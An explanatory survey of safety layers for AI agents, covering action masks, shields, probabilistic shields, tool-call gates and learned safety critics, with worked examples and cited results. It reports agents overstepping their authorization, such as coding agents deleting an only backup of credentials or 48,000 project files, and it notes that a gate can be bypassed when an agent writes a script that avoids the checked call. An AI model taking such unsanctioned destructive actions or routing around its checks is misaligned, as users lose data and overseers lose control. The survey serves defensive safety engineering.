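# Hand-Written Action Masks and Learned Constraint Models for Deployed Agents

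## What decides whether an agent's action may run?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as steering a car, moving a robot arm, or running software functions that send email, transfer money and delete files. Many agents choose their actions with a trained model, and trained models make mistakes. Developers therefore often add a separate layer that checks each action before it runs and allows it, blocks it, or replaces it with another. Some layers apply explicit rules in ordinary code, while others use a model to judge whether an action is acceptable. The layer matters most when the result can't be undone, as with a collision, a payment to a stranger, or the deletion of a file that has no backup.

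### State, action and policy

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A *state* is the situation at a given moment. For a car, that means its own position and speed and those of the vehicles around it; for an office program, it might mean the conversation so far and the contents of a shared drive. An *action* is something the agent can do next. A language model's action is usually a *tool call*, a structured request to run a function with named arguments, such as the path of a file to delete. A *policy* is the rule or model the agent uses to choose an action. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to a probability distribution over actions, so the same state can lead to different actions at different times.

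The constraint layer adds one more function, which Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write as φ(s, a) in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It equals 1 if a verification procedure has shown action a to be safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. A developer can apply it before the agent chooses, so that the agent picks only from the actions with value 1. This is an *action mask*, a function of the current state that marks each available action as allowed or forbidden. The developer can also apply it after the choice and replace a rejected action with a safe one, possibly the one nearest to it. A *safety filter* is any layer, written or learned, that passes, changes or replaces the action an agent proposes.

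The effect of a refusal depends on the system. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a tutorial on the control of physical systems, divides a safety filter into three parts: a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposal when the monitor flags it. A moving car needs the fallback because rejecting a steering command does not stop the car. For tool calls, *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate that allows, blocks or substitutes an action before it takes irreversible effect, and treats a block as having no outside effect. For example, refusing a deletion leaves the file in place, though the refusal may change what the agent tries next, which Ray models separately.

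The layer has to sit at a point that every relevant action crosses. In the driving example of Kushwaha and colleagues, the filter sits between the agent's steering and acceleration outputs and the commands the car executes, and it enforces a minimum distance to other objects. A robot may need two such points. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes a decision gate that screens plans, to catch a misread instruction early, and an action gate that limits motor commands just before they reach the machine. It also requires that no proposal can bypass these gates. Computer security had this requirement long before language-model agents existed. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies it to tool calls and credits James Anderson's criteria for a "reference monitor", which must run on every access, be tamper-proof,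 and be small enough to verify.

### Written and learned constraints

A *written constraint* is an explicit rule, readable as code, logic or a formula, that gives the same answer for the same input. A simple example is an *allowlist*, which lists the permitted actions; the system refuses anything else or sends it for further review. More elaborate written constraints, known as *shields*, look ahead and forbid any action that would make a violation unavoidable. A *learned constraint model* is a trained or prompted model that judges whether an action is acceptable, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. One type, the *permission checker*, is a language model that approves or blocks a software agent's tool calls in place of a human.

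Code can fully enforce only some policies. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. Code can add up the transfers to each recipient and refuse any that would exceed a daily cap. It can also refuse to send anything once the user has revoked access. A third policy forbids emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Code can check the list, but it has no exact test for whether text contains personal data, so Ray leaves that decision to a judge that will sometimes be wrong.

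Either ordinary program code or a learned model can enforce a hand-written rule. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, uses both methods. A user can write a rule that denies a particular command, and Anthropic states in the product's documentation that Claude Code itself enforces such rules, whatever the model does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode whose default settings contain more than twenty block rules in plain English, such as rules against mass-deleting cloud storage or disabling logs. A language model reads these rules and decides whether a proposed action falls under them. The constraint in auto mode is therefore a learned one, even though its rules are written out, because each decision depends on a model's judgement.

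*NOMOS* (2026) reverses this arrangement by automatically compiling an organisation's written policies into gates for tool calls, which fixed code then enforces. The paper contrasts this with GuardAgent, an earlier system in which a language model writes and runs new checking code for each request. VeriGuard, which the paper also discusses, falls in between. A verification program proves properties of VeriGuard's policy code in advance, but a language model still translates the agent's data into the code's inputs at every check. A rule can therefore be *hand-written* by people or *model-written* by a language model, but either kind counts as a written constraint only if fixed code makes the decision.

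### An office agent deletes old test files

Suppose an employee asks an office agent to delete the old test files on a shared drive. The agent searches the drive and proposes deletions one at a time. One possible constraint is a written rule that permits deletion only inside the folder `test-output`. Another is a learned checker that reads only the employee's request and the proposed command. The table shows how each constraint handles four invented proposals.

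| Proposed deletion | What the file is | Folder rule | Learned checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| `archive/test_log_2023.txt` | The employee's own stale log, saved in the wrong place | Blocks, wrongly | Allows |
| `test-output/pricing.xlsx` | A colleague's only copy of a spreadsheet | Allows, wrongly | Blocks |
| `test-output/final_results.csv` | Output of an old test that nobody needs | Allows | Blocks, wrongly |
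| `archive/old_test_plan.docx` | A colleague's current working document | Blocks | Allows, wrongly |

The folder rule depends only on a file's location, so it fails whenever the location doesn't reflect what the employee meant. The checker depends on how well the command fits the request. A file with "final results" in its name looks like finished work, and "old test plan" looks like what the employee asked for. Neither layer has information about who owns each file and whether anyone still needs it, which would settle all four cases.

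In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a directory of five files: two trash files, two project files, and a backup holding the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the agents destroyed the backup. Qu and colleagues class this as a failure of authorization, since an agent can finish the stated task and still do damage that the user never sanctioned. A task's *authorization scope* is the set of objects and operations the user has permitted for it, and users rarely spell it out. In paired tests whose prompts differed only in whether they stated the scope explicitly, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it.

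Anthropic reports similar cases from its own staff. One agent was asked to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base) and issued a command to delete the branches on the remote server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another agent was told "cancel my job" and tried to delete the computing job with the closest name. Anthropic designed its checker to block both actions. When the checker does let a dangerous action through, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as consent, much as in the last row of the table.

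### Miss rate, false-block rate and coverage

The *miss rate* is the share of forbidden actions that a layer lets through, and the *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. (Anthropic and many others call them the false-negative and false-positive rates.) In the table, each layer lets through one of the two forbidden deletions and stops one of the two acceptable ones, so both rates are 50% for both layers. Yet the layers have no errors in common, which shows that constraints with identical rates can behave quite differently.

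The rates also have different denominators, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose the agent proposes 200 deletions in a month, of which 190 are acceptable and 10 are not. The folder rule stops 19 of the 190 acceptable deletions and lets through 3 of the 10 unacceptable ones, so its false-block rate is 10% and its miss rate is 30%. Of the 26 deletions it stops, 19 were acceptable. An employee who looks only at the blocks will conclude that the rule is mostly a nuisance, because the three files it failed to protect don't appear there.

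Some written constraints are designed to allow only actions that a procedure can prove safe. Krasowski and colleagues point out that these are only a subset of the actions that are safe. Such a constraint may therefore block a harmless action, but it never allows a dangerous one if its model of the system is right.

*Coverage* is the share of realistically possible harmful actions that the constraint recognises. It differs from one minus the miss rate because a miss rate is measured on a particular collection of proposals. Suppose the month's record contains only deletions, but the agent could also overwrite a colleague's spreadsheet with an empty one, or move it to a bin that empties every night. A rule about deletion recognises neither action. Each such route lowers the rule's coverage but leaves its measured miss rate at 30%. Coverage is therefore much harder to measure, because somebody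 has to work out what could happen as well as count what did.

### Three places where a constraint can fail

The rule may be wrong or missing. The folder rule wrongly treats everything in `test-output` as disposable, including the colleague's spreadsheet. Better code would not help, because the code already implements the rule correctly. A learned checker can fail in the same way if its training or instructions poorly distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

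A correct rule can still lead to the wrong decision if the facts it is applied to are wrong. *Grounding* is the step that turns raw input, such as camera images or a command string, into the facts that a rule refers to. The folder rule, for example, depends on where a file is, and the path alone doesn't reliably show that. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* give the example of `/repo/exports/latest`, which appears to be inside `/repo` but can be a link to `/private/payroll`. The slides recommend following the link before comparing folders.

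A confusion of this sort seems to have caused an accident in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a developer wrote in a since-deleted Reddit post that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a live project. The agent was rebuilding a test environment. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent mistook Windows junctions, which point to other locations, for ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. The agent made this error itself, but a folder rule that compared only the text of paths could well have approved the same deletions.

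Learned checkers also have grounding problems. Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, to keep hostile text away from it. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, if the user never named a particular job, the checker cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

Enforcement may also be incomplete. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, observe that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. If the office agent writes and runs a short script that deletes the files, a rule attached to the delete function is never checked, so the files are deleted even if the rule is sound and the facts are correct. According to the UT Austin slides, Claude Code has the same limitation, because its permission rules govern tool calls but not what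 a program does once a call has started it.

### Safety training and sandboxes

Developers also commonly use safety training and written instructions to keep an agent from doing harm. Both influence which actions the agent proposes, whereas a constraint layer determines which proposed actions may run. Safety training changes the policy itself, so that the agent becomes less likely to propose a harmful action. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version that adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the agent's reward. This method needs no explicit model of the environment, but it doesn't formally guarantee that the trained agent will behave safely. Written instructions guide a language model without changing its policy through training. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents an external checker for tool calls, treats the checker and safety training as complementary, because a checker doesn't require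 retraining the agent and can catch mistakes that the trained model still makes.

Qu and colleagues ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, inside several agent products, and the share of runs in which it overstepped ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%. This suggests that training alone does not determine how an agent behaves. The product that stops to ask before continuing had much lower rates than the more permissive ones, but the products also differ in other ways, so the asking may not account for the whole gap.

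A *sandbox* limits where actions can have effects. The operating system confines the agent's programs to certain folders or network addresses, regardless of the reason for the action. In its documentation for the coding agent Codex, OpenAI separates the sandbox, which sets technical boundaries, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. Commands that the agent launches inherit the sandbox's limits, so a sandbox can block the script that the delete rule missed. If the office agent is confined to `test-output`, no script it writes can affect the archive. But the sandbox will still allow the agent to delete the colleague's spreadsheet, as the written rule did, because the spreadsheet is inside that folder.

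Developers often combine the two controls at the sandbox boundary. In one mode, OpenAI's Codex can request permission to act outside its sandbox, and a separate agent judges the request based on the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI keeps the roles separate because optimising an agent to finish a task pushes it to treat the boundary as an obstacle.

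### Grounds of comparison

We can compare written and learned constraints on four grounds. Coverage, as defined above, is the extent to which a constraint recognises the harms that can really arise. Portability is how well a constraint keeps working, without new rules, training or calibration, when the agent, its tools or its surroundings change. Auditability is how easily another person can later establish why the layer allowed or stopped an action, and reproduce the decision. Failure modes describe how a constraint typically goes wrong, including whether its errors repeat predictably and how it handles inputs that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the data used to train or calibrate it.

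## How does a hand-written mask work, and what can it guarantee?

A neural network that chooses an agent's actions usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The standard conversion, softmax, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. If a written rule forbids the first action in the current state, the program sets that action's score to minus infinity before the conversion. The first action then has probability zero, and the other three rise to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their proportions stay the same, so the second action is still about 2.7 times as likely as the third.

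An action mask only prevents the agent from choosing actions that the rule forbids in the current state, and it does so however badly the network is trained. How useful this guarantee is depends on the rule and on what can happen after the next action.

### Training with a mask

A policy-gradient algorithm trains the network by raising the score of an action that led to a reward and lowering the others. For a reward of 1, the chosen action's score rises in proportion to one minus its probability, and each other score falls in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the agent takes the second action. Without a mask, the four scores change in proportion to −0.644, +0.763, −0.087 and −0.032. With the mask, they change in proportion to 0, +0.335, −0.245 and −0.090, so the score of the first action, which is forbidden, does not change.

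Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that this is a correct gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either keeps a score or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. They also tested masks in a small strategy game where an agent directs a worker to harvest resources. At each step the agent picks a unit by naming a square on the map, and usually only two squares hold a unit it can use. A random pick is valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

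The masked agents reached the target score of 40 on all four map sizes, after 9% of the training steps on the smallest map and 18% on the largest. For comparison, Huang and Ontañón trained agents that could make invalid choices but were usually penalized for them. With the best penalty setting, these agents also scored 40 on the smallest map, but no setting gave an average score above 1 on the three larger maps. Most of the penalized agents learned to avoid invalid units but hardly ever found the reward.

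Huang and Ontañón then removed the mask from trained agents. The average score fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, where the agents picked an invalid unit about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. They emphasise that the agents kept some useful behaviour, and on the larger maps these agents did far better than those trained with penalties. For a safety rule, the invalid picks matter more. The mask had kept the scores of forbidden actions out of the updates, so training did little to lower them. The experiment is small and several years old, but the zero gradient follows from the arithmetic, whatever the size of the network. A developer who trains with a mask should expect to keep it in place afterwards.

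### Why one step ahead is not enough

The mask in the strategy game checked only whether a choice was valid at that moment. Such a mask can allow a choice that leads to failure a step later. For example, a cart moving at its top speed of three cells a step, with two free cells between it and a wall, can reduce its speed by only one each step. A mask that looks one step ahead forbids the cart from keeping its speed, which would take it into the wall, but allows it to brake to two. That move uses up both free cells. The cart can then slow only to one, so it hits the wall on the next step.

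A cart at speed three needs three free cells to stop, two for the step at speed two and one for the step at speed one. The mistake therefore came earlier, when the cart had five free cells and kept speed three. That move caused no collision, but it led to the hopeless position above. Braking to two instead would have left three free cells, more than the cart needed to stop.

A program can find the hopeless states by working backwards. It first marks every state in which all available actions cause an immediate crash, namely speed two with no free cells and speed three with none or one. It then marks any state in which every action leads to a crash or to a marked state, which adds speed three with two free cells. The next pass finds no new states, so the program stops. A shield forbids every action that leads to a marked state. At speed three with five free cells, it would make the cart brake.

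### Synthesising a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues automate this reasoning for learning agents. People write a safety property and a model of the environment, and an algorithm works out which actions a shield should forbid. In one example, the agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and learns to save energy, while the shield must keep the tank from overflowing or running dry. The valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

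The property is written in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. `G` means "at every step" and `X` means "at the next step", so `G(level < 100)` means that the level always stays below 100 litres. The rule for closing the valve is `G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)`, which means that whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

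The model can be rough. For the tank, it gives the inflow through an open valve as 1 to 2 litres a second and the outflow as 0 to 1 litre a second. It leaves out how energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn.

The algorithm turns the property and the model into a two-player game. The environment player chooses the next sensor reading from those the model allows, and the system player chooses the valve setting. The system player loses if the property is ever violated. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system player can avoid losing whatever the environment player does. It corresponds to the unmarked states in the cart example. The shield allows an action only if every possible next reading keeps the game in this region.

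The tank's game has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks any action that opens the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the three-second rule, though it is not written in the property. An open valve may let in 6 litres before it can close, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to the forbidden 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never violates the property as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, nothing the agent did afterwards could rule out a violation. Their simulated car still crashed at the end of training without a shield and never crashed with one. Shielded agents also learned faster in most of their tasks, though the shield made no difference to performance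 in the Atari game *Seaquest*.

Krasowski and colleagues judge this construction suitable only for small, discrete state spaces, because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of states. For continuous systems such as drones, other methods calculate which states the system could reach and check that all of them are safe. One of the most general, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. Methods that enclose the reachable states in simple geometric shapes scale better but can't represent every safe set.

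### When every action carries some risk

A shield that forbids any chance of a violation may forbid almost everything. If the cart's brakes fail one time in ten, no action of a moving cart near the wall is entirely safe. Probabilistic shields accept a limited risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a software library that computes the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* as

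risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · m(*s*′)

Here P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′, and m(*s*′) is the probability of a violation from *s*′ under the safest possible behaviour. The shield allows the action if its risk is no higher than a threshold the user sets.

Suppose the cart has speed two and one free cell, and that a failed brake leaves its speed unchanged. Braking works with probability 0.9. If it works, the cart has speed one and no free cells, so it must brake again, with a 0.1 risk of crashing. If it fails, the cart crashes. The total risk of braking is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. This exceeds a threshold of 0.05, but keeping speed makes a crash certain. When every action exceeds the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows the least unsafe one, so the cart can brake even though the risk is almost four times the threshold.

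Even if every action meets the threshold, the total risk can exceed it. The formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but an agent pursuing reward may not. If a safe action is always available but the agent takes a 4% risk of crashing at each of 15 steps, each choice passes a 5% threshold, yet the chance of a crash over the whole run is about 46%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield design removes this problem entirely. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.) Suppose chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, each side offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the user tolerates a 50% risk of failure. An agent that takes the fatal action on only one side meets the limit,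 while an agent that takes it on both sides always fails. When the agent is on the left, the shield can't observe what it would have done on the right. Blocking the fatal action on the left therefore interferes with an agent that would have been safe on the right, but allowing it on both sides lets an agent exceed the limit. For any tolerated risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can guarantee the limit without sometimes blocking an acceptable agent.

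Their remedy is to record the risky choices the shield has already allowed, and to allow another only if the worst permitted behaviour stays within the limit. The table gives their results for a simulated delivery drone with a tolerated risk of 20% and an agent that ignores safety.

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 24.0% | 100% |
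| Classical shield, which takes no avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold on each choice | 24.0% | 100% |
| Record of allowed choices, built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Record of allowed choices, built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The threshold shield blocked no choices here, while the classical one blocked four in five. The two new shields block a share between these two and stay within the limit, but building them can take many recorded choices, and the method requires a complete model of the environment's probabilities.

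### Masking, replacement and projection

Once a developer can tell safe actions from unsafe ones, there are three common ways to keep an agent to the safe ones. Suppose a steering command can lie between −10 and 10 degrees, only commands between −4 and 4 are currently safe, and the agent proposes 7. *Replacement* discards the proposal and runs a safe action instead, such as a random command within the safe range or a prepared emergency manoeuvre. *Projection* runs the safe command nearest to the proposal, which is 4. *Masking* restricts the agent's choice beforehand. Since a continuous range has no list of scores to edit, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the agent's whole output range to the safe range, so 7 becomes 2.8. This also changes proposals that were already safe, so 3 becomes 1.2.

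The methods need different information. Replacement needs a check on one proposal and at least one safe action in reserve. Masking needs a large part of the safe set at every step, before the agent has proposed anything. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, perhaps with a control barrier function (a formula that turns limits on the state into limits on the command) to define the safe ones. Distance makes sense for steering angles, but there may be no useful way to decide which safe tool call is "nearest" to deleting a file. Replacement also has the practical advantage, which Alshiekh and colleagues point out for shields placed after the agent, that it works with a policy that has already finished training and doesn't require the agent to receive the shield's state.

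Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods in simulation, where agents had to balance an inverted pendulum or hold a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and gave all three methods the same set of safe states. On the quadrotor task, agents without a safeguard violated the safety limits during training, and agents with any of the three safeguards never did. Replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least, although the researchers had to measure intervention differently for masking. Reducing the reward each time the safeguard changed an action improved both replacement and projection, and raised their average reward above that of the unprotected agents.

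This ranking may not hold elsewhere, because both tasks have few dimensions and the continuous mask is deliberately simple, requiring the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range. In a driving study by Brosowsky and colleagues, which Krasowski and colleagues cite, masking converged slightly faster than projection.

Projection probably did worse because of *action aliasing*, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. In the steering example, proposals of 5, 7 and 10 all become 4 and earn the same reward, so the agent gets no signal that 5 was nearly acceptable and 10 was far off. The effect depends on how the developer connects the projection to the learning algorithm. If the projection is treated as part of the environment, the agent has to learn its effect indirectly, through its estimate of future reward.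 If the projection is the last layer of the policy network, part of the training signal is lost as it passes back through that layer. For example, a small change to a proposal of 7 leaves the output at 4, so the derivative is zero.

Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more harm in the second arrangement. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions. A proposal of 5 then receives a penalty of 1 and a proposal of 10 receives a penalty of 6, which restores the missing information. With suitable penalties, the second arrangement matched or outperformed the first across a range of tasks. Aliasing reduces what the agent learns from its mistakes, but neither it nor the penalty affects safety, since the executed command is 4 in every case.

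### What a gate can enforce on tool calls

Tool-using agents raise a different problem, because a payment or an email can't be taken back and there is no limit on what it can contain. Ray asks which policies a gate in front of the tools can enforce without ever letting a violation through or altering a run that would have complied. Ray first assumes that code can answer every factual question in the policy without error. The enforceable policies are then exactly the *safety properties* that the gate's memory can track. A policy is a safety property if every violation of it is complete by a definite moment, as when a transfer exceeds the daily cap.

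A gate cannot enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, nobody can tell whether a confirmation will come. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never arrive, but blocking it may stop a run that would have complied. Some older designs for monitoring programs solve this by holding the payment back until the confirmation appears, but a gate has to decide before the next action. A developer would have to write a different policy that a gate can enforce, such as "no second payment until the first has been confirmed".

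Ray also shows that it can be impossible to check in advance whether a set of rules can ever block anything. No program can do this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, and may test whether a counter has reached zero. Such rules can imitate any computer program, so the check would have to solve the halting problem. The check becomes possible if counters only increase and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number. This narrower language still covers spending caps, usage quotas, "authenticate before access" and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

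When a policy depends on a fallible judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data, the developer has to trade misses against false blocks. Ray uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma to show that, for a single decision based on fixed information, each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate. Combining more judges or adjusting thresholds can't beat that limit without new information. Ray also calibrated 23 language-model judges to a target miss rate of 5%, using only 35 examples of violations, and for every judge the procedure chose a threshold that blocked everything.

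The effect of blocking actions is hard to predict from logs, because a block changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems with the same error rates and identical behaviour when no gate is present. After a first block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Only a trial with the gate on can distinguish them. In Ray's trial of 949 episodes per condition, an agent without a gate completed 25.4% of its tasks. A strict gate blocked 78% of its calls and reduced completion to 18.0%, while a milder one blocked 12% and left it at 24.3%. The strict gate prevented most of the attacks in the trial, but the milder one had no statistically significant effect on them.

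### What every guarantee assumes

The proofs hold only if the model is correct. The model may be simpler than reality, but Krasowski and colleagues require it to cover everything relevant to safety that the real system can do, including disturbances. If the cart's brakes can fail and the model doesn't include this, the shield will let the cart come too close to the wall. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, any behaviour that contradicts the model counts as a win for the system player, so the proof guarantees nothing from that point on. Fulton and Platzer, whose work Krasowski and colleagues survey, add a monitor that compares each observed change of state with the model. This can reveal a wrong model, but only after the real system has done something the model doesn't allow.

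The shield also needs the correct state. In TempestPy, the user writes a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, and the shield looks up which actions are allowed in that state. Suppose the cart has speed three and five free cells, but the function reports six free cells. The shield then lets the cart keep its speed for one more step, which would be safe with six free cells but makes a crash unavoidable with five. No proof about the shield would reveal this grounding failure.

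A correct shield enforces only the property as written. The formula for the water tank doesn't mention temperature, so the shield would let the agent supply cold water. Krasowski and colleagues note that developers often deliberately weaken the property to "legal" safety, which doesn't cover accidents that other parties cause and the agent can't avoid, so a car that is provably safe in this sense can still be in a collision.

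Finally, a safe action must always be available. The proof by Krasowski and colleagues works by induction, because the system starts in a state that has a verified safe action, and each such action leads only to states that also have one. If the system starts outside that set of states, or a disturbance pushes it out, a simple mask may block every action. Every score is then minus infinity, and softmax divides zero by zero. Programmers often use a large negative number such as −100,000,000 instead. But if all four actions receive that same score, each gets a probability of 0.25, and the agent can take any of the forbidden actions.

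Software agents usually have an easier fallback, because the gate can refuse an action. Ray's proof assumes that a refusal is always safe and ignores delays and retries. That is reasonable for a single deletion or email, but less so in the middle of a longer operation. If a gate lets an agent debit one account and then refuses the matching credit, the refusal leaves the accounts wrong.

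## How is a constraint learned, and what do its scores mean?

A shield can look ahead only if somebody has modelled how the environment behaves. That model may be too hard to build for a robot walking on rough ground, and nobody can write an exact test for a rule against emailing personal data. A learned constraint model is trained on examples and takes the place of the missing model or test. It usually returns a number, and the developer has to work out what the number means and how high it can be before the layer blocks the action.

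### Safety critics

A *safety critic* is a model, usually a neural network, that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation later on. Its training data are records of what an agent did and whether a violation followed. *SEVI* (2026), a paper on robot arms that learn by physical practice, defines the critic's value as the discounted probability of a future violation if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Let *c* be 1 if a violation occurs on the current step and 0 otherwise. The value then satisfies a recursive equation:

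Q(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) · γ · E[Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the action the policy takes there, E is the average over both, and γ is a discount factor below 1. If a violation occurs now, the value is 1 and the factor (1 − *c*) removes everything that comes later. Otherwise the value is the discounted average of the next value. In training, a program takes one recorded step at a time, computes the right-hand side, and moves the critic's estimate for the left-hand side towards it. Over many records, a crash raises the estimates for the earlier actions that led to it.

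If the cart has speed three and five free cells, keeping its speed makes a crash unavoidable, but the crash comes two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the step that ends in the crash has value 1, the step before it 0.9, and the decision to keep speed 0.81. The critic can learn these values from records of crashes, without a model of the brakes. But discounted scores understate distant danger. This crash is certain but scores 0.81, and a certain crash seven steps away would score only 0.48.

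The critic's score also depends on how the policy usually behaves after the next action, whereas the probabilistic shield in TempestPy assumes the safest possible behaviour. If the cart's policy rarely brakes, any speed near the wall will get a high score, including speeds from which braking would be safe. If the policy later takes more risks than it did in the records, the scores will be too low.

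Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use a simpler design without the recursion in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They label each state of a simulated four-legged robot by whether the robot fails within a fixed number of steps. As the robot gets better at walking, failures become rare, and a critic that trains mostly on recent records can lose its ability to recognize them. Ju and colleagues therefore store failures separately and mix a fixed share of them into every training batch. They found that a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic tended to become overcautious on unfamiliar ground, which reduced the robot's reward and could also lower its success rate.

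### Violations while the critic is learning

A critic trained from scratch cannot protect an agent from failures the critic has not yet learned about. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) measured how many violations remain while the critic is still learning. The agent crosses a simulated grid city. Half of the episodes take place at school time, when pedestrians stand along the shortest route. The larger map also has a military zone that the agent must never enter.

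The agent chooses among four *options*, each of which drives it to the next intersection in one direction. The critic estimates the probability P(*s*, *o*) that the whole drive is safe:

P(*s*, *o*) = E[p(*s*, *a*) · (β(*s*′) + (1 − β(*s*′)) · P(*s*′, *o*))]

In this equation, p(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the next move is safe, and β(*s*′) is the probability that the drive ends at *s*′. If a drive has three moves, each safe with probability 0.9, the probability that the whole drive is safe is 0.729. The single-move probabilities come from a hand-written logic program that checks only the four neighbouring cells. The critic extends this rule over a longer stretch of road without requiring a model of the traffic.

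The resulting filter multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This makes a risky option less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the policy gives 99% to an option with safety 0.1 and 1% to an option with safety 0.9, the agent still takes the risky one about 92% of the time after the adjustment.

Ascari and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. They tested a critic trained alongside the policy and one trained beforehand. The table gives the reduction in violations compared with other methods that also solved the task.

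| Map | Compared with | Critic learns alongside the policy | Critic trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | No safety mechanism | 87% fewer | Near zero violations |
| Large | Adjustable penalty on violations | 83% fewer | Near zero violations |
| Small, with inertia | Adjustable penalty on violations | 80% fewer | 99% fewer |
| Small, with inertia | Fixed penalty on violations | 79% fewer | 99% fewer |
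| Small, with inertia | Filter that checks one move ahead | 75% fewer | 98% fewer |

At each step on the small map, the agent has a 30% chance of being forced to repeat its last move, so checking only the next move is often too late. That probably explains much of the gain in the last row.

Even a large percentage reduction can leave a fair number of violations. In tuning runs on the large map, the method with the adjustable penalty produced about 770 violations, so 83% fewer would leave roughly 130. The near-zero results depend on experience gathered before the count began, and gathering it may well have involved violations too. These do no harm in a simulated city. The conditions also made the critic's task easier, because the rules were assumed to be correct, the sensors had no noise, and the critic's only inputs were the agent's position and whether it was school time. It could learn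 the dangerous places on one map, but it would have to learn them from scratch on another.

### Inferring limits from demonstrations

When violations are too damaging to record, a developer can use demonstrations by people or programs that already respect the limits. These demonstrations contain no examples of forbidden behaviour, so a learning algorithm has to infer the limits from actions the demonstrator avoided even though they would have helped achieve the goal.

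Suppose a delivery robot always takes twelve steps around a room when a straight line through it would take eight. The whole room might be off limits, or only one strip of floor, or the robot might just be avoiding a thick carpet that drains its battery. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early example, selects the constraints that make the observed demonstrations most likely.

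These assumptions settle the ambiguity, though not always correctly. If the robot is penalized only for steps, something must block the eight-step route. The smallest constraint that explains the detour is one forbidden strip, which leaves the rest of the room open even if people are working there. Inferred constraints also tend to miss hazards such as an open stairwell that isn't on any shorter route, because the demonstrator had no reason to go near it and the data contain no evidence that it is dangerous.

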